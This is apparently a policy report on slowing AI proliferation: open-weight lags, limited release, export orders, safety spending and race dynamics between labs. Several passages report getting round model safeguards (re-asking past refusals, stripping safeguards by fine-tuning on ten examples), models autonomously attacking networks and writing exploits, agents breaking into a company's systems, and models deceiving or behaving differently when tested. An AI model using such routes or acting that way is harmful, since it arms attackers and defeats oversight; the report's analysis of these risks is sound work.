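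Developers can also keep their methods secret. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared misuse, and released progressively larger versions until November. By August, two Brown University graduates had trained and published a replica. Secrecy about research ideas is also hard to enforce. An analysis cited in Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) found that about half of the new methods behind two leading open models had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Governments have no reliable way to find every cluster that small. Scher considers requiring review of papers before publication, but as part of an international halt, because a rule in one country would leave researchers elsewhere free to publish. Some methods, like the Transformer, help most in large training runs, so knowledge of which ideas work at scale may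 be the most important to keep secret.

Employees take that knowledge with them when they leave. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of people relevant to advancing the frontier. A court can punish an employee who takes files, but California, where much of the industry is located, refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements. In the 1990s the United States and its partners paid Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would be less tempted to work for would-be proliferators. AI researchers already have much better civilian offers, many from the companies that a government might want to slow down.

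### How long does withholding last?

A developer that withholds a new model's weights, instead of publishing them as soon as training ends, keeps the capability from everyone else until somebody publishes an equivalent model. The lag between closed and open models is therefore a rough measure of how long withholding delays the spread.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its Capabilities Index, the gap was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the average lag was about three months in October 2025, so it has not obviously been shrinking. These figures may understate the lag if developers of open models tune them more closely to public benchmarks than developers of closed models do.

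The most detailed evidence on cyber skills is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short tasks such as finding a flaw in a program. It also tested whether they could attack simulated networks on their own. One of these attacks required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

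On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On the long attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that hadn't been the best of its time. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It warns that this estimate covers only cyber skills, and that open models may take longer to match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The simulated networks also had no active defenders.

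A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability when the frontier is moving fast. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" on cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI put the cyber lag of its successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months. The House committee cites an unnamed American developer's claim that the newest model from GLM's maker could build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, five months after Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release. The American developer sells a competing product, but its claim is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

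Once the delay is over, attackers get the capability without the safeguards. AISI met few refusals, and got past V4-Pro's by asking again. The open models were also cheaper to run. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of the older Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

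### Limited release

A developer can also offer remote access to chosen customers only. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and some 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that when the next models came out in June, everyone could use Fable 5, but Mythos 5 was limited to Glasswing partners.

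In September 2026, OpenAI announced that the public version of GPT-6 Astra would refuse advanced cyber requests and that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. It planned to widen access later through a programme called Daybreak.

Limited release gives the chosen defenders a head start that lasts roughly until open models catch up. Organisations outside the programme, including most hospitals and small software projects, have to wait for others to fix flaws in the software they use. The developer decides who counts as a trusted defender, although the US government began to take part in that decision in 2026.

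On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that, to comply, the company had to disable both models for all users. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Three advisory opinions on the department's website, the earliest from 2009, do not treat remote use of software as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

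Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using rules about foreign military intelligence to restrict all foreigners worldwide. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5. Four days later it dropped the licence requirement for both models (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

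The order was clumsy, but Anthropic withdrew two models from customers around the world within about a day. If the company had published the models' weights, the order would have had no effect on anyone who had already downloaded them.

### Should developers be free to publish weights?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare the most dangerous AI capabilities to fissile material and argue that governments should keep them from terrorists by tracking chips, securing weights and requiring safeguards. Publishing a model's weights defeats the last two measures. It also can't be undone, whereas a developer that withholds a model can still publish it later. This is a strong reason to withhold a model that might help someone kill a great many people, but a weak one if the likely harm is more convincing spam.

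In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restrictions may move the danger somewhere less visible. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District and writes with poorer countries in mind. Only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with the chips AI needs, so most of the others can't train an advanced model and must download one or depend on a foreign company's service. If people in those countries can't download a model openly, Gomes expects them to turn to unofficial copies, foreign clouds and suppliers outside Western rules.

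His evidence for this is mostly indirect. He cites chip smuggling, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade bans, but a ban that some people evade can still reduce the number who have a dangerous model. He also notes that researchers removed a closed model's safeguards by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. This is a weakness of closed models, but their developers can detect the attack, block the customer and repair the safeguards, which nobody can do for every downloaded copy of an open model.

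Gomes would rather put the controls in hardware, using chips that can prove what they are running and block unapproved work. This would allow wide access to model weights while keeping some oversight. But the chips already in use lack these features, and small models run on ordinary computers. His proposal might work for the largest models some years from now, so it offers little to a developer deciding whether to publish weights this month.

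Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts most open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

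Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, called open weights "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in frontier models. The International Center for Law & Economics replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. If Ball is right, publishing weights spreads existing capabilities faster but delays new ones, so a government would have to decide which effect matters more. Investors have kept funding ever larger models despite free competitors, which suggests that the slowing effect has been small so far.

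A proposal published by Tech Policy Press takes a middle position. It would allow open models but require their developers, like any other developers, to reduce foreseeable risks. This seems right in principle but is much harder to apply, because users can remove the safeguards that developers build into open models. In practice, developers would have to test models before release and keep the most dangerous ones closed, or leave dangerous material out of the training data.

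### Washington and Chinese open models

The best open models are mostly Chinese, and they are popular with American companies. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from one service that sends requests to many models. In August 2026, 60 per cent of its American traffic went to open models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text.

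According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List in 2025. By November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, the government had still not restricted or punished any of them, but was discussing whether to make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The House committee wants to go further by banning the models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Singh reports that an employee of one leading laboratory told Nikkei Asia that Chinese developers fear Congress will make it illegal to download their models.

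These measures might reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, but they would do little to stop proliferation, because a criminal in another country could still download the model. The burden would fall on law-abiding American companies, as it did with encryption, and a ban on downloads might face a similar First Amendment challenge. Uren finds the committee's account of the security risks "a bit handwavy" and prefers its proposal to support American open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would also promote them. Supporting these models may be good industrial policy, but it would add to the supply of powerful models that anyone can download.

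China's government could do more to slow open models than America's can. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese companies' AI technology, including open models. If Beijing stopped these companies from publishing their best weights, open models would probably fall further behind closed ones, at least until American or other developers released comparable open models.

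### Restraint in biology

Genome sequences are also hard to hold back, but someone who downloads a sequence still needs the DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. Several large suppliers agreed in 2009 to do both. Most American guidance on screening has been voluntary, though in 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise that policy.

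Screening takes time and money, so a supplier that skips it can offer lower prices or faster delivery. Buyers can also avoid the supplier's check by printing DNA in their laboratory, unless the printer's manufacturer has built in a check. Still, screening has become more valuable as knowledge spreads. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, note that four leading AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2025 that their models often exceeded human experts in biology. Such a model may help with the instructions, but the user still has to get the material.

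Trying to control the knowledge itself has been less successful. In 2011 two research groups made a bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets through the air. An American advisory board asked them to leave the details out of their papers, and the Dutch government made one of the groups apply for an export licence before sending its paper to an American journal. The board then changed its mind, the Dutch granted the licence, and both papers appeared in 2012 after a delay of only months.

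By withholding funding, the United States held back a line of research for three years that customs controls could not have stopped. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, it stopped funding new experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause affected about 20 projects, roughly half of which later received exemptions. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such research. The pause didn't bind private funders or other countries, and it didn't affect results that were already published.

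Biologists have also tried to stop a technology before there is anything to leak. In December 2024, 38 scientists urged colleagues in *Science* not to create mirror bacteria, cells built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. They feared that immune systems would fail to recognise such cells, which might then spread through people, animals and plants. They expected that making one would take at least a decade, and asked funders not to support the work. No company was selling a product that depended on mirror cells, so few people had to give anything up, though Kate Adamala, one of the 38, abandoned her own research towards making one.

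## Does investing in safety restrain a technology, or replace restraint?

A government can fund safety research without asking anyone to give up their work, as Kate Adamala gave up hers, which may be why Suleyman's plan begins with such funding. But the funding restrains a technology only if developers change what they do.

People use "safety investment" to mean at least three things. Safety research makes the technology itself safer, for example by finding out why a model deceives its users and how to train it not to. Defensive work protects people against misuse, with software patches, vaccines or DNA screening. A safety condition is a rule that a developer must show its system is safe, or spend a set share of its resources on safety, before going further.

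*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) calls for research on open safety problems, such as how to oversee a system that can produce false but convincing answers. It also calls for tools to defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats, and for governments to be able to halt development "until adequate protections are ready". Of these three measures, only the last, a safety condition, slows a developer directly. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues expect capable AI systems to get around human-made defences eventually. Stronger defences would have to use AI, so developers would first need to know how to make that AI safe.

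### Changing the order of arrival

Safety research and defensive work can still change which technologies arrive first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing those that increase it, an approach now usually called differential technology development. In the chapter *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg finds an early version among the Mohists of ancient China, who taught defensive warfare to cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

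*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) uses climate policy as its model. Governments can limit coal, but they can also help low-emission energy arrive sooner. The paper calls this kind of replacement a substitute technology, and recommends advancing substitutes along with safety and defensive technologies.

If a defence is expected three years after the danger it is meant to counter, developing it sooner can close the gap just as well as delaying the danger, without requiring customs enforcement.

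To use this approach, a funder must be able to foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. Foreseeing the effects is hard when the same experiment could help people prevent harm or cause it. The researchers who made bird flu spread between ferrets said they were helping the world prepare for a pandemic, while their critics worried they had shown others how to start one.

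In a 1955 passage quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that the parts of technology are so intertwined that suppressing the harmful ones would mean ending technological progress altogether. He added that attempts to keep military science secret succeed for "perhaps half a decade". His objection applies mainly to slowing harmful technologies, since a funder can speed up a vaccine without separating all good science from bad. Half a decade would also be a long delay for AI, which export controls on chips have probably slowed by a year at most.

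*Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the peer-reviewed version of Sandbrink and colleagues' paper, still suggests delaying or halting some technologies as well as advancing others. Differential development therefore includes restraint, although a funder can advance some technologies without restraining others.

### The proposals and their price

Suleyman wants an Apollo-scale programme and a law that makes companies spend a minimum share of their research budgets on safety. Bengio and colleagues ask major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use combined. The New Lines Institute (2026) asks for much less, $1.5 billion over five years, for neuro-symbolic systems to be used where failures could be deadly. These systems combine machine learning with explicit logical rules.

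The usual argument for publicly funding safety research is that a company pays the full cost of the research but shares the benefits with everyone. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls this a market failure. It points to the US National Institutes of Health and says the agency's spending on biotechnology increased patents without crowding out private investment.

Nobody knows how much a safety programme would lower the risk, so analysts sometimes calculate how much it would have to lower the risk to justify its cost. A RAND report of October 2025 used this approach to compare ways of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks. The discussion site Society Speaks (2026) describes a later break-even analysis of a major national investment in trustworthy AI. That analysis varies the assumptions about risks, benefits and costs.

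If a programme costs *C* and a disaster would cause a loss of *L*, the programme breaks even if it lowers the probability of the disaster by *C*/*L*. Suppose *C* is $10 billion and each life is valued at $10 million, the figure the US government generally uses when it sets safety rules, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

| Deaths in the disaster | Loss | Fall in probability needed to break even |
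|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100 billion | 10 percentage points |
| 100,000 | $1 trillion | 1 percentage point |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | 0.1 percentage points |
| 340 million (the whole US population) | $3,400 trillion | 0.0003 percentage points |

If the programme has only a one-in-ten chance of working, then to break even it must lower the probability of disaster ten times as much when it does work. For a disaster that kills 100,000 people, that means a reduction of ten percentage points, which is impossible if the original risk was five per cent. Economic benefits would make the programme easier to justify. American output is about $30 trillion a year, so if more reliable AI raised it by a thirtieth of one per cent for a single year, the programme would pay for itself without preventing any disaster.

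Almost any programme, even a badly designed one, passes the test in the extinction row, so the calculation can't show that research is a better use of the money than restraint. It does show that people can support the spending without thinking disaster is likely. The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes this point about AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person who faces it.

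### What companies and governments spend now

Companies don't publish comparable accounts of their safety spending, so outsiders count papers and people instead. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety. That figure can't be compared directly with their target of a third, which applies to budgets, because one large experiment can cost more than a hundred theoretical papers.

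For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. He used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, then fitted a trend for each company. The safety share was rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at DeepMind, but it had a clear downward trend at Anthropic, which is surprising because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety.

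The Anthropic result is probably a poor guide to its spending. A reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many safety posts on a separate site, which Finke hadn't searched. Another noted that companies rarely publish the work that improves their best models, so nobody can use public sources to calculate safety's share of the research that matters most. DeepMind's share also looks lower because it publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models. Finke said his figures accurately measured something with a "dubious" connection to the real question.

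Staff counts have similar problems. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Such a count depends on job titles, so it may omit an engineer who secures model weights but will include a safety researcher whose work mostly improves the product.

Public spending is easier to trace. In 2023 the British government gave £100 million to the task force that became AISI, and in 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute that became CAISI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* found that about 6 per cent of the US National Science Foundation's AI grant funding went to robustness, meaning reliable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, and about 2 per cent each to fairness and to interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs.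 Privacy's share rose from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent. The share of funding that counts as safety is therefore much larger under a broad definition than under a narrow one.

Percentages can also mislead when the total is growing. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to making superintelligent AI safe. If a company's compute doubles every year, 20 per cent of its original stock is only about 1 per cent of what it has four years later.

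### Who gives up the compute?

Whether a safety quota slows AI development depends on whether the chips for safety research would otherwise have trained better models or served customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company during the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. In Gan's reference case, the period lasts 18 months, and the company puts 50 per cent of its compute into capability research, 5 per cent into safety research and 45 per cent into serving customers.

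If the safety quota takes compute from customers, every capability still arrives on schedule, but customers get less service, so diffusion slows a little. If the quota takes compute from capability research, the frontier advances more slowly. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute, so halving research compute cuts the speed by only 29 per cent. The company's total compute also doubles every six months, which makes up part of the loss.

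The table applies these assumptions to Bengio and colleagues' one-third target and to a proposal in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours slowing AI. The proposal would reserve 70 per cent of compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety, leaving 5 per cent for capability research.

| Allocation | Effective capability research share | Length of the period | Delay |
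|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 50% | 18 months | none |
| A third of research compute on safety, with customers giving up the extra | 50% | 18 months | none |
| A third of research compute on safety, with capability research giving up the extra | 37% | 20 months | 2 months |
| AI Futures minimums | 5% | 33 months | 15 months |
| AI Futures minimums, if safety work also advances capability | 10% | 28 months | 10 months |

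Even the one-third target, which is far above what companies probably devote to safety now, would add at most about two months of delay. The AI Futures minimums would add much more, mainly because they reserve so much compute for customers. A government could get most of that delay by capping capability research, without any safety requirement.

Gan's own results might seem to favour replacing restraint with spending. He assumes a 75 per cent chance that development at full speed ends in catastrophe, a figure he presents as a judgement, not an estimate. Safety research at customers' expense, done mostly early on, lowers this to 51 per cent. The best rule he tested that also slows capability research lowers it by less than one further percentage point.

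That comparison assumes a low cap on the services customers may lose. With a higher cap, slowing capability research becomes the less harmful way to free compute for safety, since customers lose more with each further unit of compute taken from them. It is also less harmful when a company already devotes most of its compute to research, because taking some away then causes little delay. Gan cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, in his model, taking compute from capability research is better.

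### Is safety a moon landing?

All these calculations assume that more effort produces more safety. Mitcham and Fuchs doubt this because they think AI safety is more like ending poverty than landing on the moon. In Issues in Science and Technology, they argue that an international safety programme would be a "wicked problem of the highest order" even with enough money. One government ran Apollo, and anyone could see on television whether it had succeeded, whereas an AI model might behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

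The objection is strong against a single programme to "solve" AI safety, but weaker against the many narrower tasks a programme could fund, such as protecting model weights from theft, detecting misuse or making cheap respirators. Success at these tasks can be tested, and engineers often achieve it. Bengio and colleagues admit that some of the deeper problems may need breakthroughs and that nobody knows whether technical work can solve them in time. They want more research partly because so few people have worked on these problems.

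Some forms of restraint become less useful if safety research is unproductive. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a cap on how much risk a developer may run each month. When safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the main case, the cap raises the total chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. The developer has to go much more slowly to stay under the cap, and a small monthly risk over many months can add up to more than a large one over a few. The result depends partly on how one scales the hazards, but it is a good reason not to treat time as valuable in itself.

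### Safety that sells

Much AI safety work helps developers deploy the technology faster and does not restrain its spread. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published a way to train an AI system on human judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used this method to make its language models follow instructions, and it became one of the main techniques behind ChatGPT.

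Supporters of public funding often present faster adoption as a benefit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* cites a poll in which 32 per cent of Americans trusted AI, and argues that the lack of trust will slow useful applications. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) warns that untrustworthy models scare customers away. If these papers are right, successful safety research speeds up the spread of AI.

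Safety work that makes a product more reliable can also increase its sales. This matters less if the aim is to keep the technology from terrorists, who gain nothing when a hospital adopts a more reliable diagnostic system. It is a bigger problem for people who worry about the most advanced models themselves, because extra sales pay for larger training runs. But companies already have a commercial reason to do safety work that pleases customers. Governments can fund work that doesn't, such as studying whether a model would resist being shut down, or protecting people who never bought the product.

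### Relabelling

A company that must devote a quarter of its compute to safety has an incentive to label more of its work as safety. Regulators would struggle to dispute the label, because a method for checking a model's reasoning may also improve it. Finke had difficulty sorting published titles, which suggests that secret experiments would also be hard to sort.

The AI Futures Project proposes that the regulator enforce publication rather than judge each experiment's purpose. Companies would publish the results and code from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay for all of the research but have to share the findings with its competitors. The minimum share of compute for safety would start at around 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies used it all for capabilities, and rise to perhaps 25 per cent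 once the arrangement seemed to work.

This is a clever answer, but if companies have to publish too much, they will keep their best models and methods out of the safety experiments, making the results less relevant. The proposal therefore lets them withhold code that would expose a model's architecture, but someone has to police each exception. In the table above, safety work that doubles the effective share of capability research shortens the delay by five months.

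Publication can also work against export controls and secrecy, because foreign developers can read published methods too. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that companies publish more about their training methods and models' capabilities, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 in 2020, partly to help outside safety researchers. A government that wants both wide safety research and a long lead over its rivals will have to decide case by case which it values more.

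### Preparing for the spread instead

Some researchers think governments put too much effort into keeping capabilities scarce. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, made this case in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She wants society to prepare during what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it becomes widespread.

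She objects to nonproliferation because it becomes more intrusive every year. If a model takes 10,000 GPUs to train today and better methods cut that requirement tenfold a year, it will take only ten GPUs after three years. A government that could once keep the capability scarce by watching a few data centres would then have to watch small businesses and universities. This is part of why Suleyman fears that governments will resort to total surveillance.

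In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that a model often lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email to a company's customers, for example, might be marketing or fraud. Email filters, browsers and banks have more of that context, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences there. They also think nonproliferation makes society fragile, because it leaves a few companies in control of a technology everyone uses, so a failure at one of them can hurt everybody.

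In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. They divide the measures into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. For example, even without knowing which AI model a ransomware gang used, police could target its payment channels, and hospitals could fix vulnerable software and keep good backups so they can continue treating patients after an attack.

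Spending on resilience is also useful if the AI threat never comes, because backups help against fires as well as hackers, and clean indoor air stops ordinary flu. RAND researchers suggest that a country good at managing AI incidents may also gain an edge over its rivals if such incidents become common. A country can build much of its resilience by itself, whereas many forms of nonproliferation need foreign suppliers to cooperate.

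But resilience depends on someone doing a lot of unglamorous work. The company that releases a model doesn't replace the old computers in a rural hospital, and the hospital may not be able to afford new ones. An attacker needs only one of the many weaknesses that defenders have to fix. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox suggest that people can remain vulnerable after a fix is published.

The case for resilience is strongest for frequent, small harms. Banks get better at stopping fraud because they see a lot of it. A society can't learn this way from an engineered pandemic that kills millions the first time, or from an irreversible loss of control over AI. The AI Futures Project therefore wants risk assessments to anticipate failures rather than study them afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried because they expect the pace of organisational change to spread AI's economic effects over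 decades, leaving time to notice problems and respond.

Given that expectation, delay matters more to their argument than their criticism of nonproliferation suggests, because the society they describe also needs time to adapt. They think slow-moving organisations will provide most of that time without nonproliferation controls. Toner's buffer is also a delay, and a longer one would give defenders more time to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues explicitly present adaptation as a complement to controlling what companies develop and how it spreads.

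Advocates of delay make concessions too. Esvelt wants to keep virus blueprints scarce mainly until detection and defence are ready. Sytsma (2026) concludes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that export controls and similar tools can buy time but may not contain AI permanently. He thinks that in the long run governments will have to control whatever people need to cause harm with a model, which in biology would include synthetic DNA. The Institute for Progress proposes a rule under which, if automated AI research passed a danger threshold, companies would have incentives to move compute and staff from that research into wider use of existing AI, safety work or social resilience.

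The two groups still disagree about how much effort to put into lengthening the buffer. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives one reason to start early. If a technology's harms are harder to mitigate once it is widely used, a year of preparation helps more before it spreads than after. The four to seven months that AISI measured for cyber skills are long enough to patch a browser, but a hospital may need years to replace the software in its scanners.

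## Do companies keep promises to hold back, and what do audits and licences add?

The developers of the most advanced models could give everyone else more time to prepare by working more slowly. Since 2023 they have made several public promises about safety, a few of which included stopping, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both temporarily stopped some of their work. But a company that stops alone may lose customers and staff to one that continues, and it can usually withdraw a voluntary promise at any time.

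### Why competition punishes restraint

Suppose two companies, A and B, are equally close to a new kind of model that will earn $100 billion for whoever finishes first. If they finish together, they split the money. Racing means skipping safety work, and each company that races adds a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The table gives each company's expected earnings in billions of dollars, with A's first.

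| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | 0, 90 |
| **A races** | 90, 0 | 40, 40 |

A and B each earn more by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and expect $40 billion each, although they could have had $50 billion each if both had held back.

Now suppose A has a one-year lead and the safety work takes six months. A will finish first whether or not it does the work, and B's racing adds no danger while B is only repeating what A has already done. A expects $100 billion if it does the safety work and $90 billion if it doesn't, so it holds back. If the work takes eighteen months, B overtakes A and A has a reason to race again. A company can therefore pause for about as long as its lead without being overtaken.

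A greater danger also changes the result. If one company racing alone created a 60 per cent chance of disaster, A would earn only $40 billion by racing while B held back, so both could settle on restraint. But A would still do better to race if it thought B was racing, so each company needs to know what the other is doing.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm's capability is ahead of it. The leader may race to a certain distance past the safe level, then pause until safety research or its rival catches up. In the model, only racing is stable when the danger is low, only this kind of pacing is stable when it is high, and either can happen in between.

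Two firms that both start at the safe level do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together if

*h* ≥ (1 − *v*) × *m*

where *h* is the yearly hazard from racing, *v* is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, and *m* is the rate at which profits grow when both race. If *m* is 20 per cent a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, *h* has to be at least 10 per cent a year. Two firms that care only about profit would therefore rather race than accept slower growth, unless racing carried roughly a one-in-ten chance of disaster every year. The firms in this model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if they also counted harm to society.

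They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their best models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had concluded the opposite, that teams are in more danger when they know more about one another. In their model each team chooses its level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close only gives it a reason to cut corners. Real developers make new choices every few months and can respond to each other, so the later model is a better guide to whether developers should be open about their progress.

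People in laboratory games behave roughly as these models suggest. In the game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, but each unsafe choice adds to its risk of a setback. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and that they responded to their opponent's last choice. A company that has fallen behind may be the least likely to keep a promise to hold back.

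*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience, harm that falls on others, and competition with rivals. Liability could make a company pay for some of the harm, and a rule that covers every competitor could weaken the competition. A company's promise to hold back does neither, though breaking it may embarrass the company.

### The White House pledges of 2023

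Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward people who report flaws and label AI-generated images and sound. None of the eight commitments was to delay or withhold a model, so even perfect compliance would have done little to slow the technology's spread, except by making weights harder to steal.

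Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had satisfied them by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off.

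Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and none got more than two of the three points. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only the lower figure is possible given these scores. Companies scored highest on labelling, partly because those that make no images or sound got full marks automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them.

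These scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. Companies had promised to publish only some of this information, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. The study also can't show whether the pledge changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define compliance and require companies to report on it.

### Seoul and the promise to stop

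At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frontier safety policies, which set out the safeguards a developer needs before it trains or releases more capable models. Each policy would set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

Many companies kept their promise to publish policies. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count twelve companies that have them, including Anthropic, which released its first version before Seoul. But more than two years after Seoul, the Future of Life Institute, in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), was still urging two signatories, Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, to publish full policies.

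According to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to pause, but only if well-funded developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. Neither company said what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it.

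### How Anthropic tied pausing to its lead

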